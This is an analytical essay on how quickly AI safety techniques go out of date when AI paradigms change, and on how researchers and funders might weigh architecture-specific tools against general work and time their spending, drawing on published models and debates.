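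Second, a new paradigm might replace the current one. They argued that the current paradigm has a head start in money and expertise, and that investors have little reason to fund alternatives while it keeps producing results. But they added that if frontier models keep getting more expensive to train, a cheaper way of building AI becomes more attractive.

If AI progress stalled, much of DeepMind's safety research would lose its relevance, but much of the danger would also go away. If a new paradigm took over instead, the danger would remain but many of DeepMind's plans would no longer apply, and Shah and colleagues write that they would have to fundamentally reconsider their approach.

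Their paradigm is very broad, though. The alternatives they mention are computer emulations of human brains and AI that makes little use of learning, so replacing the transformer wouldn't count as a change of paradigm. Some of their methods would still work without transformers. For example, amplified oversight, a form of scalable oversight, requires a model that can learn from feedback and explain mistakes, but it doesn't require a transformer.

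Shah and colleagues also endorse slower research that could provide more safety in the long run. Their examples are agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems in general), the science of deep learning, and formal methods (which aim to prove that a system meets a specification). They see these as worthwhile bets outside a frontier developer's main approach.

### How soon could a new paradigm arrive?

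In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander roughly estimates when the next advance as important as the transformer will arrive. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The transformer is nine years old, so the next such advance should take about nine more years. But the estimate has a wide spread, and Alexander puts the chance of one within three years at 25%.

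His figures fit a simple formula. If something has lasted a years, then:

chance of replacement within t years = t/(a + t)

The table applies this formula to features of AI that safety techniques depend on.

| Feature | Age | Chance of replacement within one year | Chance of replacement within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 16 years | 6% | 16% |
| The transformer | 9 years | 10% | 25% |
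| Reasoning models | 2 years | 33% | 60% |

The rule uses no information about AI except dates, so these numbers are only a starting point. Alexander expects the next advance to come sooner than the rule predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI systems will increasingly join them. But he also thinks developers won't risk a new paradigm while they can still improve language models by scaling them up.

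If scaling stops working, he expects developers to spend a few confused months trying the alternatives that researchers have already proposed. A promising one could then advance very quickly. Five years passed between the transformer in 2017 and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computing power. A safety team might therefore have much less time to adapt its tools than it would have had after the transformer appeared.

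Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, expects even less warning. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that superintelligence will come from a new paradigm closer to the human brain's learning algorithm, and that language models will never reach it. Once this kind of AI does anything impressive, he thinks it may take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. He expects the transition from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent to take two years at most. That would be too little time to build new safety techniques, so people would have to develop them while the new paradigm still looked unimportant.

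Byrnes's conclusion follows if his premises are right, but his post doesn't defend the premise that language models can't reach AGI. He also expected them to remain ordinary productivity tools, like code editors, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which agents devised and tested alignment methods for days with little human help. His alternative, research on brain-like AI, depends on one kind of AI too, and may be as obsolete as research on transformers if the next paradigm doesn't resemble the brain.

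### Must today's results outlast the paradigm?

The alignment researchers John Wentworth and Ryan Greenblatt debated this question in public. Wentworth thinks a research field usually has a hard central problem, and that nobody makes much lasting progress until someone finds the paradigm that solves it. In his view, small results within an earlier paradigm mostly don't carry over.

Greenblatt replied that many fields advance through small improvements that fit together. To make AI more capable, one group can find better data, another can improve the training algorithm and a third can speed up the hardware, and the gains multiply. He gave medicine, mechanical engineering and computer chess as other examples. In each of these fields, a new paradigm has at some point made much of the earlier work obsolete, but in many fields this is rare. He didn't think it was obvious that this would happen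 in AI safety before AI can do all the work of human researchers.

A mechanical engineer who joined the discussion described something between the two approaches. In robotics, one or two large bottlenecks usually hold everyone back. Gearboxes used to be one, and now the main ones are batteries and machine vision. After engineers solve a bottleneck, the solution needs only small improvements and stays useful while they work on the next.

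Wentworth thought it extremely obvious that a new paradigm would make today's safety research obsolete before superintelligence. He accepted that AI might take over most of the research before then, but he didn't think this would solve the problem. People would still have to judge whether the AI's ideas would work on systems unlike any they had seen. Otherwise they might accept "slop", research that looks good on a quick reading but is wrong. They would therefore need to understand a lot about what carries over between paradigms before handing over the work.

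Greenblatt disagreed that people must be able to judge this research directly. They might instead test the AI's judgement on other questions and, if it proved good enough, trust it to decide what to do next, much as they might trust another group of people. Wentworth answered that this approach would still require people to solve what he considered the hardest parts of aligning superintelligence. They would have to tell good work from slop, and be sure that the more powerful systems the AI builds would stay aligned too.

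The two agree that AI far beyond human ability will probably not use today's methods, but they disagree about how much people must understand before the handover. If Greenblatt is right, work tied to a particular architecture only has to stay useful until the handover. Alexander's rule of thumb gives the transformer a 75% chance of lasting three more years, so a handover within that time would probably involve an architecture people know.

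If Wentworth is right, some people need a more general understanding no matter how long the transformer lasts. Greenblatt thought careful use of current strategies might reduce the risk of handing over to superintelligence to about 25%, or perhaps considerably less. A 25% risk would still be a strong reason to look for something better, including through more general work.

### What can go wrong with general work

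General work often provides little feedback. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair describes his work in the field as reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems. He has never felt that he needed an experiment. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, and he thinks current models don't show the behaviour he is studying. He compares his work to that of Alan Turing, who worked out what computers could and couldn't do before anyone had built a modern one.

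A critic replied that people remember the few elegant theories that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. Most pure mathematics never has a practical use. The critic also pointed out that humans and current AI models already behave like agents in some ways. A theory of agents that can't explain either probably won't explain the first dangerous AI.

Another commenter defended theory with examples such as relativity, information theory and Turing machines. They argued that most experiments are forgotten too, and that one success on this scale could be worth many failures. The critic replied that successful theories survived because scientists later tested theories against experiments and corrected or abandoned those that failed.

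Even if a funder finds Turing's example convincing, investing in stages works only if the first stage shows whether to continue, and six months of theory may reveal very little. The funder could ask for partial tests, such as checking whether a proposed definition of an agent sensibly classifies people, thermostats and today's AI models.

General work may also come too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky, once the best-known advocate of agent foundations, has concluded that too little time remains for it to have a significant impact. But *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) argues that a research programme can be useful even if people never finish it, because they can direct capable AI to continue it. Without the unfinished work, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

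Nesov's argument is a good reason to write down clear problems and partial results, but it doesn't favour every theory. One commenter warned that if the early work is badly mistaken, AI researchers may inherit the mistake, and doubted that agent foundations would give them a better starting point than progress in less speculative areas. The argument is therefore stronger for work that states a problem well than for work that only begins a possible solution.

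Work that takes years to pay off can also be less likely to come too late than people assume. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Toby Ord considers a book that needs five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, where transformative AI means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have with unlimited time. Ord guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI.

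### Comparing a specific tool with general work

Suppose a team can build a tool in three months that provides a benefit of 10 a month until the paradigm ends. Or it can do nine months of general work that provides a benefit of 4 a month until the horizon, the date after which neither project matters. (The numbers in this example and its later variations are illustrative.) If the paradigm ends at month P and the horizon is month H, then:

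value of the tool = 10 × (P − 3)

value of general work = 4 × (H − 9)

| Case | Paradigm ends | Horizon | Value of the tool | Value of general work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pace | Month 18 | Month 36 | 150 | 108 |
| Only the paradigm's life halves | Month 9 | Month 36 | 60 | 108 |
| The horizon halves too | Month 9 | Month 18 | 60 | 36 |

At the original pace, the tool is worth more even though it stops working halfway to the horizon. General work becomes the better choice if the paradigm ends sooner and the horizon stays where it is. If the time to each is halved, the tool is better again, because preparation takes up half of the general project's remaining time. In this example, general work is better only if H, the month of the horizon, is greater than 2.5 × P + 1.5, where P is the month the paradigm ends. If the paradigm ends at month 9, the horizon has to be later than month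 24.

Faster AI progress favours general safety work only if it shortens each paradigm more than it shortens the time left. People who argue that fast progress makes work on today's architectures pointless often overlook that it also shortens the time left.

The evidence suggests that the time left may be shrinking faster. METR estimates that models have been improving about twice as fast as before, and developers still use the transformer. If dangerous capabilities arrive sooner but the architecture doesn't change, P stays at 18 while H falls to 18. The tool is still worth 150, but the general work is worth only 36. This could change if AI systems become good at inventing architectures, but in experiments so far they have mostly reused published ideas.

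Lead times may also change, because AI agents can probably speed up building a tool more than serial work on a theory. If the tool in the table's last case took only a month and a half to build, its value would rise from 60 to 75, while the general work would still be worth 36.

The comparison also assumes that the team builds just one tool. Suppose a new paradigm arrives every nine months and the team can build a tool for each in three months. Over 36 months, the team builds four tools, each worth 60, or 240 in total. The four tools take 12 months of work, compared with nine for the general project, but are worth more than twice as much.

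Rebuilding a tool leaves people with no protection for the first three months of each paradigm, which is a serious drawback if the harm is irreversible. Rebuilding is impossible if nobody knows how to make the tool work on the new kind of model. General work is most valuable where either problem is likely.

### Do early dangers deserve more work?

A team also has to decide which future it is preparing for. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared preparing for human-level AI that arrives within 20 years with preparing for human-level AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. He noted that in the early case, researchers may do better to make assumptions about what kind of AI will arrive, so that they solve at least some cases, because there may be no time for a more comprehensive approach.

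Almost everyone he knew of thought the later case much more likely. But if AI comes late, many people will have decades to work on its safety, while only people working now can help if it comes early. Cotton-Barratt assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so that each doubling of the total work raises the chance of success by about the same amount. An extra month of work then matters less the more work a problem will receive in total. This gives:

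value of early-case work / value of later-case work = (p_E/p_L) × (n_E/n_L) × (r_L/r_E)

E and L stand for the early and later cases. The symbol p is the probability of each case, n is the relevance of work done today, and r is the total work each problem will receive.

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The medians were 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work. Their product is 3.3, so an extra month of work on the early case was worth about three times as much as one on the later case, even though the early case was much less likely.

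This counts only the direct effect of the work. In a second model, work done today also leads to more work later by attracting people and attention, and the later case is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was somewhere between the two models.

The estimates varied so widely that combining the lowest ones in the first model gives a ratio of 0.12, while combining the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude, and that people may have been neglecting the early case. One reason he suggested for this neglect is that nobody likes to spend 20 years on something that will probably look like a waste of time afterwards.

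The model still works with more recent dates, if "early" now means within five years. Ord's one-in-five chance makes the ratio of early to late probability 0.25, close to the figure from 2015. If relevance is still 1.5, work on the early case has higher direct value as long as the later problem eventually receives at least 2.7 times as much work. That seems likely, since there will be more years to work on the later problem and probably more researchers.

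However, the dangers of AI arriving soon are no longer so neglected. Ord believes that the world does too little to prepare for them, but that people already working on making AI go well may focus on them too much. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away. If it arrives in 2035, he expects the technology, the leading companies and the politics to be very different from today's, so he would put less effort into approaches that depend on current details.

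*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research group Forethought, compares the expected effect of work if AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside how likely each date is. It roughly estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be about 30% to 50% more valuable if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, partly because institutions would have more time to respond.

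Someone therefore does more good by preparing for 2027 only if they can reduce the risk of takeover by at least 30% to 50% more in a 2027 scenario than in a 2035 one. For example, if they could lower the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, they would need to lower it by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 one.

Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately meet this condition. Funders may not, because they need time to find projects and help them grow. Researchers who already know how to test current models have an advantage on architecture-tied projects, while funders have more time to support general work such as theory, training and institutions.

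The note also suggests that the current paradigm may be unusually safe, since language models learn a lot about human values from their training text. AI that learned by playing strategy games from scratch might be much harder to align. If so, people would especially need safety work that carries over to a new paradigm, though such work may not exist.

### Degrees of generality

Few projects are completely specific or completely general. Research on detecting deception, for instance, could produce any of the results in the table.

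| Result | Example | What it needs | What is likely to end its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | A probe trained on one model | That model's activations | The next model |
| A method | A procedure for training probes | A neural network and labelled examples | A better method, or AI with very different internals |
| A test | A set of situations in which a model might lie | A model that answers in text | Models that get nearly full marks or recognise the test |
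| A concept | A precise definition of deception | A system that can mislead people | A better definition |
| A trained team | Researchers who have adapted probes to several models | Salaries and access to models | Staff leaving, or AI that does the job better |

Results further down the table depend less on the architecture, but they don't always last longer. SWE-bench Verified can test any model that writes code, yet it lasted only 18 months, for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture.

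Generality can also mean how widely a method's conclusions apply across a model's inputs, which is how Shah and colleagues grade interpretability methods. They rate probes as fairly specific because a probe usually works best on the kind of data it was trained on. Dictionary learning, a family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, can cover everything in a model's training data.

The ranking may reverse when the model changes. Shah and colleagues rate probes as needing few resources and dictionary learning as needing many, so a team can replace a probe with much less effort than a sparse autoencoder. A team that wants its work to be general should therefore decide whether it expects the inputs or the model to change.

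A moderately general result can be worth more than a completely general one. Suppose the team that faces a new paradigm every nine months keeps the method behind its first tool and can then adapt the tool to each later paradigm in one month instead of three. The first tool is still worth 60, but the next three are worth 80 each, so the total value rises from 240 to 300 and the work falls from 12 months to six.

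This depends on the method carrying over to other architectures, as simple interpretability methods mostly did when researchers tried them on recurrent networks. The team can improve its chances by testing the method on a second architecture early enough to change the design.

### What a mixed portfolio buys

The field as a whole doesn't have to choose one future to prepare for. Suppose there is a 70% chance that today's paradigm lasts until AI becomes dangerous, in which case only architecture-tied work helps. Otherwise, only general work helps. (This is unfair to general work, which should be of some use in both cases.) If each doubling of the work raises the chance of success by the same amount, as Cotton-Barratt assumes, the value of one more team is proportional to:

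chance that this kind of work is the kind that helps / number of teams already doing it

With 100 teams, the best split is 70 on architecture-tied work and 30 on general work, because an extra team is then worth the same in either group. If 95 teams were on architecture-tied work and the other 5 on general work, an extra general team would be worth about eight times as much as an extra architecture-tied one. Adding a general team would be the better choice as long as the chance of a new paradigm was above 5%.

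Safety work may be heavily skewed toward today's architectures. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. His figure is only a guess, and some of these people do general work anyway. But a researcher who considers a new paradigm unlikely may still do more good by preparing for one, because so few others do.

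The rule assumes that more general work raises the chance of success, which critics of agent foundations doubt. The rule is more convincing for projects where researchers can show progress, such as testing whether safety methods work on several architectures, than for a theory that nobody knows how to check.

Cotton-Barratt recommends separate efforts for different scenarios instead of one strategy for all of them. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord similarly said that governments should hedge against early AI and also start on institutions, treaties and technical approaches that may take many years.

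A single team can do both kinds of work in turn. In the original example, if the team builds the tool first, it finishes the general work at month 12, and the two are worth 150 + 96 = 246. If it does the general work first, they are worth 108 + 60 = 168. If the team splits its time equally until the tool is ready, it finishes the tool at month 6 and the general work at month 12, for a total of 120 + 96 = 216.

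Building the tool first is also best in the other two cases in the table, because it delays the general work by only three months, while doing the general work first would delay the tool by nine. The risk is that there will always be another three-month tool to build for the next model or release. A team that means to do general work should set a start date for that work before it begins the tool.

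## How fast should funders spend if research loses value?

A research team can't save its time for later, but a funder can invest its money and spend it once AI agents do the same research for less. Suppose, for illustration, that a funder invests $100 million for two years at 10% a year, and the price of research halves in that time. The fund grows to $121 million, which buys 2.4 times as much research as $100 million would have bought at the start. If safety research quickly loses its value, research bought later will also be fresher when people need it.

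The risk is that dangerous AI arrives while the money is still in the bank.

### A model of money, research and influence

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder that controls all the money set aside for AI safety. Each year it spends some on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. It doesn't know when AGI will arrive, and it wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well.

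The stock of money grows with investment returns and shrinks with spending. The stock of research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and models that are safe to use. Each year it changes by:

change in research = x^η × R^α − δ × R

Here R is the existing stock of research and x is the year's research spending. The exponent η sets how quickly returns diminish, and extra money adds less when η is lower. Existing research makes new research cheaper if α is positive and more expensive if α is negative. The depreciation rate, δ, is the share of the stock that loses its usefulness each year.

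Cook and Corlouer guessed that η is 0.3, so doubling spending would produce only 23% more research. This makes a last-minute rush very inefficient. Spending one unit of money a year for ten years would produce ten units of research, but spending all ten in one year would produce only two. They set δ to 3%, and set α to zero because they could see reasons for it to be positive or negative.

Influence follows a similar equation, but it loses value at 25% a year and gets more expensive as other groups compete for it. Research and influence together make up "preparedness", and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. Cook and Corlouer searched numerically for the spending schedule that gave the best chance of success across all possible AGI arrival dates.

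The table shows the approximate share of its capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. Difficulty is the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median AGI date 2040 | Median AGI date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25% chance of success) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium (10%) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard (4%) | 35% | 8% | 5% |

The paper's figures for some of the hard cases vary slightly from place to place. Funders were then spending at most 3% a year, so nearly every case implied a large increase.

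A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is near, but slower spending if it is far away. With decades left, a funder on the flat, early part of the curve gains little by spending right away, and may do better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part. The schedule also matters less when the problem is hard and AGI is far away. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raised the chance of success by 39% in relative terms for a medium problem with a median AGI date of 2030, but by less than 2% for a hard problem with a median date of 2050.

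These percentages reflect what seemed reasonable in October 2022. Cook and Corlouer assumed about $4 billion was available for AI safety, based on the wealth committed to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the next month. They gave some of the other inputs about five minutes' thought. A funder today would have to replace nearly all the inputs, but can still learn from how the answer changes with each one.

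### Why a warning raised early spending

Cook and Corlouer also tried adding a warning period, in which the funder learns that AGI is close and can still spend part of its savings. When the funder could spend 10% of its savings during a six-month warning, the result was 36% better than with no warning. When it could spend 20% during a one-year warning, the result was 56% better.

In the model, a funder that expected a warning spent more beforehand, probably because the warning made early research more valuable but did little to raise the value of savings. Cook and Corlouer thought that only a few people, perhaps inside the leading AI company, could do useful research in the last months. They therefore set η for that period at 0.05, which means that doubling spending then produces less than 4% more research. They also assumed that doubling the research done beforehand would make last-minute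 research 23% more productive.

A simulation they added a month later suggests the opposite. It let most of the inputs vary and assumed that spending has the same returns during the warning as before it. The best constant spending rate was 4 to 6% a year, and they expected it to be higher without the warning. The different assumption about returns probably explains the reversal, since saving is worthwhile if the money can still buy useful research at the end.

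So the finding depends on how much research money can buy in the last months. In 2022 it was reasonable to assume very little, because nobody can train hundreds of researchers in half a year. AI agents could change this, because a funder can rent more of them in a day. If η in the warning period were 0.5 instead of 0.05, doubling spending would produce 41% more research. Cook and Corlouer suggested using the warning period to represent very capable AI tools, with high returns to research.

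### A half-life of one year

The depreciation rate determines the half-life, the time it takes for research to lose half its value:

half-life = ln 2/δ

If research loses value at 3% a year, its half-life is 23 years. Cook and Corlouer's 90% range for the rate is 1% to 20%, and even at 20% the half-life is 3.5 years. A one-year half-life requires a rate of 69%, because the rate applies continuously to a shrinking stock. A technique that is obsolete within a year therefore loses value far faster than they considered plausible for safety research as a whole.

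Suppose a funder spends the same amount every year and α is zero. The stock of research stops growing when new research only just replaces what is lost, so that x^η = δ × R. The largest stock the funder can sustain is then:

R = x^η/δ

Raising δ from 3% to 69% makes this stock 23 times smaller. One unit in the table is the research that a year's spending produces.

| Depreciation rate | Half-life | Value left after two years | Stock after five years | Largest sustainable stock |
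|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 94% | 4.6 | 33 |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 67% | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 69% | 1 year | 25% | 1.4 | 1.4 |

At 69%, research finished two years before the need date keeps only a quarter of its value. Extra money can't make up for this, because with η at 0.3, the funder would have to spend about 35,000 times as much to sustain the stock it could have had at 3%. A slowly depreciating stock takes a long time to reach its limit, though, so the 23-fold gap takes many decades to develop. After five years of spending, the gap is a little over threefold.

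The guess of 3% looks low even by Cook and Corlouer's own reasoning. They guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on 2022's language models would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050. To convert this to an annual rate, they divided by 38 years, but 2022 to 2050 is 28 years. The corrected range is 4% to 16% a year. This range covers only research on language models, so a lower rate may still be reasonable for the whole stock, which also includes people and more general knowledge.

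The mix of short-lived and durable value matters more than the average depreciation rate. Suppose 70% of a stock of research value has a half-life of one year and the other 30% loses 3% a year (illustrative shares). After two years 46% of the value is left, and after five years 28%, nearly all of it in the durable part. A funder that used one average rate would overestimate the remaining value of its tools and underestimate that of its trained researchers.

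Cook and Corlouer came closer to this in an alternate model. The funder has one growing stock of things like skills, people and trust, which it can use up to do direct work, such as putting safety ideas into practice on current systems. Direct work loses half its value every 1.4 years. In this model, the funder should do most of its direct work around the time it expects AGI. If its median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, it should start by using up no more than about 3% of its stock a year. If the median is 2030, it should start at 5 to 10%.

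### Does fast depreciation favour waiting?

It does if the funder knows the need date. Suppose the benefit is proportional to the stock of research on that date, α is zero, and savings earn a return of r a year. The funder does best if moving a dollar from one year to another would gain nothing. Annual spending should then grow at a continuous rate of:

growth in spending = (r + δ)/(1 − η)

If η is 0.3 and the funder earns Cook and Corlouer's long-run return of 8.5%, it should increase spending by 18% a year if research depreciates at 3% a year, and triple it each year if research depreciates at 69%. The final year of a five-year programme would account for 27% of total spending in the first case and 67% in the second.

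Now suppose the funder has no idea when the need will arise, and the chance is the same each year, h. The formula becomes:

growth in spending = (r − h)/(1 − η)

The depreciation rate cancels out because research done next year will go out of date just as fast as research done this year, and the funder can't time its research for a date it doesn't know. Faster depreciation reduces the value of earlier and later research by the same proportion. If h is 20%, research that depreciates at 3% is worth 87% as much as research that lasts forever, and research that depreciates at 69% is worth 22% as much. In both cases annual spending should fall by about 15% a year, because the chance of being too late is higher than the return on savings.

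Funders are usually somewhere between these two cases. They don't know when AGI will arrive, but they may know that a company plans to release a particular model next spring. They can wait to fund a short-lived tool until shortly before such a release, as long as they leave enough time to build it.

### Why Dickens's funder spends more slowly

Michael Dickens reached lower numbers in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*. His model also has one funder, an unknown AGI date and an investment return. Everyone dies unless the funder has paid for enough safety research by the time AGI arrives, and nobody knows in advance how much is enough.

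If the median AGI date is 2050, spending peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If it is ten years away, the funder spends 5% a year for the first decade and 1 to 2% afterwards. If it is 100 years away, the funder spends nothing for the first 50 years. Sooner AGI means faster spending, as Cook and Corlouer also found in most cases, but these rates are much lower than theirs.

The biggest reason is probably that the models value leftover money differently. In Dickens's model, the funder can spend it on other good things after AGI arrives, so every dollar spent on safety has a cost even if AGI goes well. Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about the chance of success, so unspent money is worthless to it. Leftover money also had no value in an earlier draft of Dickens's model, and there the funder spent a much larger share of its budget each decade, and under some conditions all of it at once.

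Dickens also assumes that a funder can instantly turn any sum into research. With no penalty for rushing, the funder has less reason to start early. Cook and Corlouer assume steeply diminishing returns, which favors spending earlier because a funder gets much more from spreading money over ten years than from spending it all in one. The funder in Dickens's model also makes decisions only once a decade, which is too infrequent for techniques that may last a year.

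Depreciation can't explain the difference. Dickens leaves it out, which amounts to assuming that research done today keeps its full value until AGI arrives. That assumption by itself makes early spending more attractive.

### Saving for AI labour

Neither model includes the possibility that money will later buy research done by AI. The philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss this in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought podcast about early-stage research. They argue that large donors should do most of their giving during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, instead of before it. Investments could be worth 10 to 100 times as much by then, and AI that can replace human workers would remove the hiring problems that make organisations slow to grow.

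They also caution that donors' values may change while they save, that new money may crowd out theirs, and that small donors have much less reason to wait. MacAskill worries that learning to give well on a large scale may take real-world experience that has to be gained in sequence, which no amount of AI labour can shorten.

In a draft, MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* recommends 30 to 50%. Manifund runs a platform for charitable grants, so it benefits when donors give sooner. Its main argument is that most future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so if those shares rise tenfold, the other donors' money will too. In its example, a donor who gives $1 billion now provides half of that year's funding, but one who waits until the money has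 grown to $10 billion provides only 1% of a trillion-dollar total.

The example works only if impact depends on a donor's share of all funding. If AI labour can usefully absorb a trillion dollars, $10 billion may still do more good later than $1 billion does now. Manifund also objects to giving AI huge sums to solve alignment when people may already have lost control. That objection is especially strong for safety research, because the money comes too late if the first dangerous systems arrive before trustworthy AI researchers do.

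The two sides may also have different goals. According to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Manifund's post, MacAskill cares more about improving the futures in which humanity survives than about preventing a catastrophe, because he thinks those futures vary enormously in how good they are. A donor who agrees has a good reason to save, but one who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe has to spend before it can happen.

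In the opening example, a funder that saves everything for two years can then buy 2.4 times as much, which produces 30% more research if η is 0.3. Research bought at the start keeps 94% of its value over those two years if it depreciates at a 3% rate (long-lived research), or 25% at a 69% rate (short-lived research). But if the danger arrives during the two years, the saved money has bought nothing, while the early research is ready and is assumed to have its full value. Spending everything at the start is therefore better than saving everything if the chance of an early danger is above 27% for long-lived research, or above 51% for short-lived research. A real funder would spend some and save some, since returns diminish.

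### What funders are doing

Large funders are speeding up. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. That sum is a quarter of what Cook and Corlouer thought the whole field had in 2022. Coefficient Giving's two main reasons are that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that organisations need time to hire and plan before a possible wave of new donations. It therefore considers money received now to be worth more than money received in two years.

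Much of this spending goes to organisations that should outlast any one technique. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, supports a new alignment research organisation called Resolution. So Coefficient Giving's reasons don't show that a funder should rush to fund tools that will soon be obsolete.

Its main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, are giving faster in other areas too. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, applies the same two arguments about future donors and slow growth to global health, where AI isn't expected to make current tools such as mosquito nets obsolete. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but *We need unhobbled donors* points out that the pledge has no time frame.

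AI companies face a similar question with computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between improving its models, safety research and customers. Safety research that takes computing power from customers does the most good early, because the knowledge it produces reduces later danger. In the main calibration, shifting computing power this way lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. Committing the computing power before anyone knows which safety technology will work has little downside under the rules Gan tested, unless the safety work also makes models more capable.

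### The missing features that matter most

The return on money spent in the last months before AGI could affect the models' results more than any other input. Cook and Corlouer used a low return, which made savings almost useless at the end, but a high return would make savings one of the funder's main assets. The evidence so far supports a high return only for research that can be clearly scored, where agents are already cheap. A funder could reasonably save for that kind of work while paying people now to decide what the agents should measure.

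The model also accounts poorly for research that others pay for, which Cook and Corlouer considered its biggest weakness. If a lot of new money is coming, a funder should do early what the new donors can't do later, such as starting organisations. But the amount is very uncertain. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that $40 billion a year depended on two AI companies going public, while Manifund assumes $100 billion a year.

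Most of that money would come from shares in AI companies, which could crash. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that several of the largest safety funders are heavily exposed. One person Chen consulted thought a crash might do less harm than it seems, because AI would probably also be progressing more slowly and funding would matter less. The risk of a crash is a better argument for selling some of the shares than for giving the money away quickly.

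For short-lived techniques, the models' most serious omission is the harm AI can do before AGI arrives. Both models count research only on the day AGI arrives. If a monitoring tool prevents cyberattacks for a year and then stops working, it adds almost nothing to the research stock five years later, so it would look like a waste of money in either model. A funder should use these models only for the part of its budget that pays for research meant to last.
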